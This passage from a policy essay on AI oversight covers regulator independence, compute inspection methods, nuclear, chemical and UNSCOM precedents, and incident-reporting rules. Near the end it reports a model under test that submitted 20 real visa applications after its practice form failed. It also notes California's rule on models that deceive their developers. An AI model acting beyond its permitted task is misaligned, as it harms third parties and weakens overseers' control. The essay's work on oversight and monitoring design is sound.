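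Separating testing from enforcement also means that a president who ignored a published warning would have to do so openly. But Congress can undermine an oversight body too. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and a new Republican majority cut off the office's funding in 1995. Multi-year funding and a governing board split evenly between the parties would help, though a later Congress could still abolish the body.

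#### State agencies and overlapping overseers

The president cannot dismiss state officials, so Illinois's emergency agency and state attorneys general could continue to enforce state laws if federal agencies became too friendly or too hostile to AI developers. These state officials answer to governors or voters and can be partisan themselves. They also could not enforce state laws if federal law pre-empted them, so a legislator who worries about political control in Washington has a reason to resist the pre-emption clause in the original FRONTIER Act, even if uniform rules would be cheaper.

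Having several overseers instead of one makes it less likely that a serious danger will be ignored, but more likely that a company will be pursued unfairly. Suppose each of three overseers has a 20% chance of ignoring a serious danger for political reasons. If they act independently, the chance that all three will ignore it is less than 1%. But if each also has a 20% chance of pursuing a company unfairly, the chance that at least one will do so is 49%. Requiring two of the three to agree on a severe penalty would reduce the chance of an unfair penalty to about 10%.

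The best arrangement is therefore to let several bodies test and publish, but to require more than one to approve a shutdown or a comparable penalty. The benefit depends on the bodies making their mistakes independently. If the same official controlled all three bodies, the chance of them all ignoring the danger would go back up to 20%. This is why the overlapping jobs in the Super Intelligence Force matter even if everyone in it is honest.

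### The British and European bodies

Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor the EU AI Office is an independent agency. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the office is part of the European Commission.

| Control | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | No known protection for the director | Civil servants, working under a minister | Commission officials, working under a commissioner |
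| Budget | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year, going by the Associated Press' comparison | Part of the Commission's budget, which the European Parliament and member states approve |
| Reporting line | Its parent institute and the Commerce Department, with a reported informal line to the White House | The department's ministers | The Commission |
| Publication | Stopped by August 2026 | Publishes research and test results, with no statute requiring it | No general duty to publish evaluations |
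| Inquiries | Tests models by agreement and cannot punish | Tests models by agreement and cannot punish | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines, subject to review by EU courts |

The British institute has much more funding than CAISI, but its formal position is hardly stronger. A minister could cut its budget or change its priorities without a new law. It also has to stay on good terms with developers because it depends on them for access. Its lack of enforcement powers does limit how far a hostile minister could use it against a company.

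The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is the best protected against pressure from any one government. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and no prime minister can dismiss the Office's staff. A panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, so a warning doesn't have to begin with a political appointee. But the Commission is a political body that wants a successful European AI industry, and most leading developers are American, so it could be tempted to treat a European company gently. Developers can challenge a fine in court, but the public has no similar way to challenge a decision to leave a company alone.

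### Would an independent body escape democratic control?

Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that voters need to know whom to blame and whom to dismiss when officials use power badly. An AI regulator that nobody could remove might block a useful medicine or tolerate a dangerous model for years. Roberts also argued that agencies shielded from the president are still subject to politics, because they often become more obedient to Congress. Sotomayor replied that the Constitution lets Congress limit the grounds for removing officials, and that the majority had given the president a licence to defy the laws he must execute (quoted in Common Dreams, *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026).

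Voters can express their views on AI through elections. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in November. This supports Roberts, at least on broad policy. But voters who want stricter safety rules cannot tell from a ballot paper whether someone suppressed a test result in July. Direct political control makes officials accountable only for what the public can see, and CAISSI stopped publishing while the administration fully controlled it.

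A sensible division would let elected politicians decide how much risk to accept and how much to spend on reducing it, while protecting the staff who measure the risk from political interference. But some decisions about measurement are partly political, such as whether to test a model for deception as well as cyberattack skills, and how much evidence is enough to call it dangerous. Politicians could approve a published testing plan in advance and then have no say over the results.

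The objection about industry capture is harder to answer. A regulator that is insulated from politics and deals with only a handful of developers is especially open to cultural capture, and it may have too few political allies to help it resist them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would be less exposed to pressure from the president, but it would be closer to the companies and could still write easy tests for them.

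Political control does little to protect a regulator from industry influence, because companies can lobby politicians too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump and spent months lobbying before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. If politicians control the regulator, a company may need to persuade only one powerful person. It would have to persuade more people, at greater risk of exposure, if the regulator were insulated from politics and had several members, rules on their future jobs and a duty to publish.

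Insulation from politics also doesn't have to be permanent. Mehta points out that the American rules for designating financial companies as a risk to the whole system became stricter in 2023, and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse this. Such changes frustrate regulators, but they are a normal result of elections when officials make them openly and apply them to everyone. An AI regulator's standards could change in the same way, after public comment and for all developers at once, but they should not change because of a phone call about one company's test results.

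## Inspecting data centres and chips within agreed limits

Fixed terms and publication deadlines limit what officials can do with evidence. Compute inspections also need limits on how inspectors gather it, because AI data centres hold model weights, source code and customers' data. Several researchers, including Baker and colleagues, have designed inspections that would let inspectors answer a few agreed questions and learn little else.

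Most of these designs are meant for a treaty between rival states, such as the United States and China. A national regulator inspecting a company would be harder to deceive, because companies rarely have an intelligence service to help them. But the company would be in a weaker position than a state, because the government inspecting it also writes the laws and commands the police.

### What inspectors have to learn

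Baker and colleagues propose that inspections start with companies declaring any large group of AI chips they own and the large jobs they run on it. A threshold of thousands of high-end chips would keep inspectors away from small firms' servers and home computers.

Inspectors would then check that the declared jobs ran as described and followed the rules, and that no large job or group of chips had gone undeclared.

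Someone determined to break the rules would look for the weakest of these checks, so a regime with a 95% chance of catching a false description but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre gives about 20% assurance. An official's request for more access can therefore be judged by which check it would strengthen. Access that only strengthens an already strong check exposes a company's secrets with very little benefit to the public.

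| Step | What the inspector must learn | What the inspector need not see |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Who owns the chips, where they are, and which large jobs they ran | Model weights, code and data in readable form |
| Confirm the declaration | Whether the listed chips are there and whether others are missing from the list | What the chips are calculating |
| Check use | Whether a sampled job matches its description and meets the rule | The contents of the job |
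| Resolve anomalies | Whether a mismatch came from a fault, a mistake or a violation | Records of unrelated jobs |
| Report | The finding, how certain it is, and any access the company refused | Nothing further: the report should contain no trade secrets |

Regulators can require developers to declare more than inspectors need. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a confidential hardware inventory modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The inventory would cover memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment as well as AI chips. But an inspector who only has to account for the chips needs just their type, serial numbers, owner and location. Details of the other equipment could reveal how a developer designs its data centres, so a regulator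 should have to explain why it wants them.

### Confirming where the chips are

The simplest method is to count the equipment in person. Accompanied by company staff, inspectors read the serial numbers on a random selection of servers and compare them with the declared list. They can then seal the equipment and leave tamper-evident cameras so that the next visit can be shorter. Inspectors can do all of this without looking at a screen or knowing what a chip is computing.

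Baker and colleagues borrow another check from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to make sure the building matches its plans. The same check would show that a data centre had no concealed rooms. Inspectors could also follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would help show that nobody had diverted large numbers to an undeclared site. Chips already in use would be harder to trace, although their owners could locate many of them retrospectively.

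An electronic location check could replace some visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. This can rule out a distant country, but it cannot identify the building or show what the chip is computing. Nvidia was developing optional software for locating its chips at the end of 2025.

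### Why a few hundred checks can be enough

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are not as declared. Each random check has a 99% chance of missing those chips, so the chance that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In general, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of chips that are not as declared and n is the number of checks.

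Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives results for other cases:

| Random checks | Chance of finding a problem if 1% are wrong | Chance of finding a problem if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips. If 1% of a million chips violated the rules, 300 random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. Officials therefore don't need unrestricted access to every machine to get strong assurance about violations of this size. Finding very small violations takes many more checks, so the legislature has to decide how small a violation is worth finding.

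The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose each chip at random from all the declared chips. If the chips fill 100 halls and all 1,000 wrong ones are in the same hall, inspectors who save time by picking three halls at random and checking 100 chips in each have only a 3% chance of picking that hall. The company must also have no influence over the choice. To keep either side from steering the result, each could commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the sum of the two could determine which chips to check.

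It also assumes that every check is reliable. If a check detected a wrong chip only half the time, the chance of finding one with 300 checks would fall to 78%, and the inspectors would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%. False alarms matter just as much to the company. If one check in 1,000 raised a false alarm, an honest company would have a 26% chance of at least one in every inspection of 300 chips.

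Finally, the sample covers only chips on the list, so it cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. To find one, inspectors need satellite images, suppliers' records or a tip from someone who worked there.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it has trained a forbidden model, so they need other evidence of its use, some of which could come from the chip itself. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software, which could then keep a signed record of the chip's work. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector run an agreed test on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

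These features give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough for a treaty. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own versions of the technology and those of its rival AMD. Manufacturers cannot fix some flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million high-end chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

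Separate monitoring devices avoid much of this expense because operators can add them to existing data centres. A network tap records data passing between machines. A power meter can help show whether the chips did more work than the company declared. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on the design of each device, keep it as simple as possible and inspect samples of it, because a careless design could let the inspector spy on the company or sabotage its equipment. The measurements have margins of error, so they suit rules that tolerate a small amount of unexplained computing.

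#### Recomputing sampled work inside the building

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines network taps with sampling in a way that keeps confidential data inside the data centre. The system would work as follows:

1. A tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and turns it into hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change, but from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data.
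2. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the data.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a small, isolated set of computers in the same building.
4. Those computers confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the original calculation and test it against the agreed rules.
5. A short result leaves the building, and the operator and the inspector both receive it.

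The system would run its checks on at least three separate sets of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, so the two sides would not have to trust the same computer. No result would leave the system unless their outputs matched. The operator could also compare everything the inspector's devices sent out with its own calculation of what they should have sent. The parts that both sides must trust would be very simple. For example, a splitter made of fused glass fibres duplicates a signal without any electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

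Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya set these targets in a working draft and invites readers to find mistakes in it. Nobody has built the complete system. A later version might use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing its data. Researchers have produced such a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes on a single chip. Cankaya calculates that, at that speed, 100 chips could check enough of the requests that 200,000 chips handle in a day to show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.03% of them broke the rules. Proofs for much larger models would take more computation.

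The design protects a company's secrets well, but a government could abuse the records it stores. The operator keeps these records so that inspectors can examine them later with new software, and Cankaya wants the system to be able to check compliance with almost any rule. One suggested rule would forbid covert influence campaigns. A government might interpret that rule to cover its critics, then search months of stored conversations for them, which would also invade the privacy of cloud customers. Any law using this design needs a use limitation (a rule that information gathered for one purpose may not be used for another) and a date for deleting records. Cankaya suggests that the computers could check that both sides had signed a program before running it, which would let the operator resist a new kind of search by refusing to sign.

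#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviewing people who work on AI projects is cheaper than using any of these devices and could begin at once. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. An inspector could ask some of them whether a declaration matched the work they did. Regular private meetings with inspectors would help staff report a violation without their employer knowing who had spoken.

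Interviewed staff can reveal trade secrets as easily as violations, so questions should stay within a scope agreed in advance. Baker and colleagues also decline to recommend better lie detectors, which would make interviews more reliable, because governments could easily abuse them. It is unclear how well interviews would work against a small group of loyal staff. Interviews may also become less useful as AI does more of the work and fewer people know what happened.

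#### Which methods are ready

| Method | What it can confirm | What it can keep private | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, seals and cameras | Declared chips are still in place | What the chips compute | Familiar from nuclear inspections, but not yet part of a similar regime for AI chips |
| Location checks | A chip is within a certain distance | All of the chip's work | Early commercial software |
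| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced a result | The code and data | On sale, but probably not secure against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Recorded traffic matches declared work | The traffic, if only hashes leave | Ordinary taps are on sale; versions for two parties that distrust each other are still designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips did no large amount of undeclared work | Models, code and data | Meters exist, but the methods of analysis are incomplete |
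| Recomputing samples | A declared job produced the recorded result | Everything except a short result | Demonstrated on small models |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any violation | Subjects outside the agreed questions | Usable now, with uncertain reliability |

Other researchers also consider the technology promising but unfinished. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models after training. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none of the 20 was rated adequate against a highly capable state running the models.

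Ansari's negative result matters less for a national regulator, because a company that cheats its own government risks prosecution and has employees who can report it. Imperfect devices combined with counting and interviews may therefore be enough. Funding is another obstacle, as Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main lines of research on monitoring devices.

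### When something does not match

A mismatch could mean that a company lied, but a broken sensor or a software error could also cause one. Cankaya warns against treating ambiguous technical evidence as proof, citing the mistaken belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to a mismatch in stages. The inspector would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific problem, then use a more intrusive method on that problem alone. A temporary pause of the chips involved, or a partial penalty, would come only after that. Cankaya also wants an agreed procedure that ends by deciding whether the mismatch came from error or malice, but leaves open what an "investigation" would involve because the question is partly political.

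This gap is the most serious one in the design for anyone worried about pretext. An official could use a trivial fault to justify searching a company they dislike, in an investigation with no clear limits. The rules should therefore specify in advance which records an inspector may request at each stage and how long the company has to answer. A different team should repeat the check before anyone demands broader access. If that check doesn't contradict the company's explanation, the inspector should close the matter in writing.

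The final report can be short. Nuclear arms control researchers developed a system called CIVET that analyses radiation from a warhead and tells inspectors only whether the warhead passes, since the full measurements could reveal its design. A report on an AI company could also state whether the sample passed, but it would need to add how many checks the sample included and what access the company refused. Without those details, readers could not tell a thorough inspection from one in which the company had kept inspectors away from anything important.

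### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most developed rules for inspecting businesses with secrets. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely visit declared chemical plants. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that a member state that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection of any site there, declared or not.

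The inspected state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but it can use managed access, which gives inspectors enough access to settle the suspicion while the site hides unrelated secrets. The convention lets staff remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the convention. A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

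The convention also guards against malicious requests. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Only specially designated inspectors may take part, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the annex on confidentiality is as binding as the convention itself, so secrecy does not depend on the inspectors' goodwill.

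National governments have turned these rules into everyday procedures. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells the officials who escort inspectors to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up any doubts during the visit. An Australian statute (Australian Government, 2014) provides for managed access and requires inspections to be consistent with an agreement about the particular facility. It also makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment or to make false statements to obtain a warrant, so it covers misconduct by both the site and the people seeking entry.

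AI regulators could adopt most of this, including the escorts, the random choice of buildings and the quick vote on abusive requests. But logging off the computers, which are usually incidental to a chemical plant inspection, would not work in a data centre because they are what the inspectors have come to check. Instead of covering the equipment, inspections would rely on recomputation inside the building.

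No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though governments accused each other of violations. Managed access has therefore been used for years in routine inspections but not in the hostile ones it was designed for. Governments may hesitate to use a politically risky power, so an AI regime should not rely on challenge inspections alone.

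### How inspections in Iraq became a cover for spying

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows what can happen when inspectors collect information that a government wants for another purpose. The UN created UNSCOM in 1991 to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Many of its experts were on loan from governments.

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, January 1999) reported that the United States had intermittently listened to the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial receivers, and the recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. According to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*, the operation also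 used a device that transmitted by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed some of the material back to UNSCOM.

Part of this work had a proper purpose, since Iraq was hiding weapons and the messages could help inspectors find them. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that American officials described the intelligence as a by-product of the inspections and denied that it was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* repeats an account from unnamed confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, that he believed Washington had used the operation to penetrate Saddam's security apparatus.

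In a second, more damaging report, Gellman (1999) cited US government employees and classified documents and wrote that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. By all accounts, UNSCOM neither authorised this channel nor benefited from it. A White House spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said that everything it did was to support UNSCOM. He would not say whether the inspectors had known.

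The Arms Control Association thought that the January and February reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. According to the Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel then recommended that inspectors be UN employees rather than experts on loan wherever possible, and that they monitor only to carry out Security Council resolutions. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after the previous teams had left.

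The spying did not cause all of that delay. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and the last UNSCOM teams left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes and weeks before the first of these reports. But the spying gave Iraq a respectable argument for keeping inspectors out, and it made honest inspectors look like agents of a hostile power.

Even good leaders at UNSCOM could not have prevented a secret operation they knew nothing about, so an AI inspection regime needs controls on each person and device. A hidden channel is much harder to maintain if the developer can examine the monitoring equipment and see every message it sends, as in Cankaya's design. Inspectors should not also work for an intelligence or police agency. This is especially relevant in the United States, where the Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

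### What nuclear inspections do and do not offer

The IAEA's most useful practice is comparing sources. Its analysts combine what a state declares, what inspectors find and information from other sources, and Krawec examined 24 of the tools they use. The easiest to copy is a database of public information, in which AI researchers could collect news, corporate announcements and shipping records about chips without any company's consent. A hardware inventory would be much harder to introduce because it needs an authority that can compel companies to declare what they own.

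The IAEA also separates inspection from punishment. It reports apparent violations to its member states and the UN Security Council, which decide how to respond.

The IAEA's methods are little help in checking what chips do. Nuclear material has a mass and emits radiation, so inspectors can measure it and see whether any is missing. They have no similar way to measure whether a chip has been running a harmless model or a prohibited one. The IAEA also has fewer ways of finding violations than its reputation suggests. Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of them from national intelligence agencies.

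An AI inspectorate might also need tips from intelligence agencies, especially about hidden data centres. It can accept them without repeating UNSCOM's experience if its inspectors confirm each tip themselves and give the agencies nothing in return except the published result.

### Who inspects, and who holds the data

A developer would trust a third-party inspectorate more than a team from a rival government, but Baker and colleagues caution that it would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence resources. One compromise is a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Within a single country, a civilian agency could send teams that include members from a body the current government does not control. Public funding would also keep inspectors from depending on the developers they inspect, as auditors depend on their clients.

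A lottery should decide most visits, with larger data centres getting more tickets. Inspectors would still need to visit a particular site when they had evidence against it, but they should state that evidence in writing and get approval from a second body (or a warrant where search law requires one). The lottery would also make harassment easier to detect. If five developers had equal numbers of tickets and one received eight of ten visits, the probability of this happening to it by chance would be less than one in 10,000, and a court could reasonably ask for an explanation.

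Keeping the data with the operator is safer than putting it in a government store, because the inspector would hold only hashes and results, which are of little use to a thief or a prosecutor investigating something else. An operator could not avoid a check by deleting the data early, because it would fail if it could not produce data matching the hashes.

Harack and colleagues instead describe a shared data centre that both sides would use after each had verified it. A single site would be easier to guard than rooms in dozens of buildings, but it would hold the secrets of several developers, and whoever gained control of it would gain access to them all. Separate rooms therefore seem better for a national regime in which political misuse is a serious concern, despite the extra cost.

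### Why remote disabling needs separate approval

Some monitoring devices could also stop chips from working. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow down unless they regularly received a digital licence confirming that their owner was following the rules. The inspector who issued the licences could disable a data centre by withholding them.

The best argument for requiring chips to have renewable licences is that it would work even on chips that inspectors cannot find. Chips moved to a hidden site would soon be of little use without new licences. Switching chips off remotely could also be faster than getting a court order if a dangerous model were escaping or attacking other computers. But the method would not affect older chips that lack the feature, and the technology to make it tamper-proof does not yet exist.

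Disabling a data centre needs a stronger justification than monitoring it, because a mistake does much more harm. After a false alarm in a monitoring system, the company has to give an explanation and perhaps undergo another inspection. If the same alarm automatically shut down the data centre, it could interrupt services at a hospital or a bank that had done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, an honest company had a 26% chance of a false alarm in each inspection, which would make automatic shutdown indefensible.

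The power to disable chips is also more useful to a corrupt official than the power to monitor them. To misuse monitoring, the official has to find or invent something embarrassing. The official can threaten to disable chips even if the company has a perfect record, and may never have to carry out the threat. A criminal or foreign government that stole the licensing key would gain the same power, possibly over many companies at once.

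Combining monitoring with remote shutdown can also make monitoring harder to introduce. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. A customer that suspects that a location check contains a hidden off switch has good reason to refuse both.

Besides approval by several parties, Baker and colleagues suggest letting the operator issue its own licences from a few known chips while the inspector watches. The inspector would learn of every licence but could not withhold one, which would preserve much of the value for monitoring without giving the inspector the power to shut the chips down.

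A legislature could approve monitoring now and require a separate vote before anyone installed a way to disable chips remotely. Supporters of remote disabling would then have to show that the danger could develop faster than a court could order the operator to cut the power. If they succeeded, the law should allow remote disabling only in that kind of emergency, require approval from bodies under separate control, and require the chips to be restored automatically after a few days unless a judge extended the shutdown.

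## Incident reports: who receives them and how they may be used

Incident reporting, unlike inspection, relies on developers to disclose their own problems. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Companies will write reports late and narrowly if officials can use them to punish, but if nobody can ever use them that way, a company could escape the consequences of misconduct by confessing to it.

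Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in fines and lawsuits. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone will find out, which would cost it $60 million. Silence therefore costs an expected $6 million, and an unscrupulous developer would choose it. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting to $5 million would reverse the choice. Raising the chance of discovery to 40% would also reverse it, because silence would then cost an expected $24 million. Better detection keeps the full penalty as a reason to prevent incidents, but it requires investigators, logs and whistleblowers that a new regulator may not have.

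### Enforcers, safety bodies and the public

A report to an enforcement agency can lead to a quick order to stop the harm, but a company's lawyers will edit it more heavily than reports to other recipients.

A separate safety body with no power to punish should receive more information. It can compare reports from several developers and warn other developers, although it cannot make anyone fix a fault. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such information, including preventing repeated harms, finding new risks and checking whether safeguards work. A safety body can do all three without fining anyone.

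Public reports warn victims and are hard for officials to suppress. But they can also reveal unrepaired weaknesses to criminals, and companies will word them with customers and investors in mind.

Developers also share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It found few details of how this works in practice, so outsiders cannot judge whether the agreement has prevented anything.

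A regime can have developers report one incident to several recipients. The developer could immediately warn the people at risk, send a detailed confidential report to the safety body within days, and publish a summary after fixing the fault.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

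The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the work, with FAA funding. NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event.
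2. NASA's analysts may telephone for details. They then remove identifying information and return the part of the form bearing the person's name, stamped with the date, as proof of the report.
3. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and alerts the FAA and industry to urgent hazards.

An FAA regulation forbids the agency to use reports submitted to NASA, or information derived from them, in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

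The FAA can still learn of a violation from radar records or a witness. In that case it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the person meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

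The waiver removes the penalty, but the finding stays on the pilot's record, so a reckless pilot cannot gain immunity by filing a report.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the accidents themselves and cannot fine anyone. A federal statute bars the use of any part of its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages arising from those accidents. The Board applies this bar to its conclusions, including its finding of probable cause, but lets litigants use its investigators' factual reports. Bereaved families can therefore rely on the flight data but must prove fault with their own experts. The statute does not address criminal trials. Because airlines and manufacturers know the aircraft best, the Board lets them help gather facts, which gives them an opportunity to steer an inquiry.

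Denmark offers the clearest evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it made reports of aviation incidents compulsory and confidential, and protected those who reported promptly from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But Denmark also began to punish people who failed to report, so the protection cannot be credited with the whole increase. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a later EU regulation as proof that a duty to report is compatible with lenient treatment of those who report.

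The evidence that the system makes flying safer is weaker. NASA has received more than two million reports, and flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, training and collision warnings have also improved. It is reasonable to believe that the system prevents accidents, but nobody has run the equivalent of the Gujarat trial, so it is impossible to say how many.

Two differences make NASA's reporting system harder to copy for AI. NASA protects individual workers who report, while AI laws require companies to report, and their employees may still fear dismissal. Removing names also protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so categories that broad would reveal very little, and competitors could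 probably guess who had reported. An AI safety body would have to rely more on legal limits on what people may do with a report.

### What AI laws require

The main reporting rules differ in what they cover and how quickly a developer must act:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from theft of, or tampering with, model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
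| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same definition | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk AI systems) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authorities, or the EU AI Office for some providers |
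| EU code of practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU AI Office |

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report incidents "without undue delay". The code, which companies sign voluntarily, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three incident-reporting provisions that stated both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, two of which were European.

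The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to notify the government of stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that in California, whether an event that has not yet caused harm must be reported depends on the clause on deception.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but its emergency services office may share them with the governor, the legislature and other state and federal agencies. EU authorities must protect trade secrets in the reports they receive. Neither rule gives developers protection like that given to pilots who report incidents. The European Commission receives reports about general-purpose models and can also fine the companies that submit them. These laws are mostly designed for enforcement, with confidentiality added to protect business interests.

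### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. According to Hoefer, the model had instructions to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the Force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement.

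The demand appears to have no legal basis of its own. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that the Force is not a regulator. The Force's chair, Jay Clayton, seemed to concede this on October 17. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he cites the visa applications as a reason the Force is considering mandatory reporting, a step that would be unnecessary if reporting were already mandatory.

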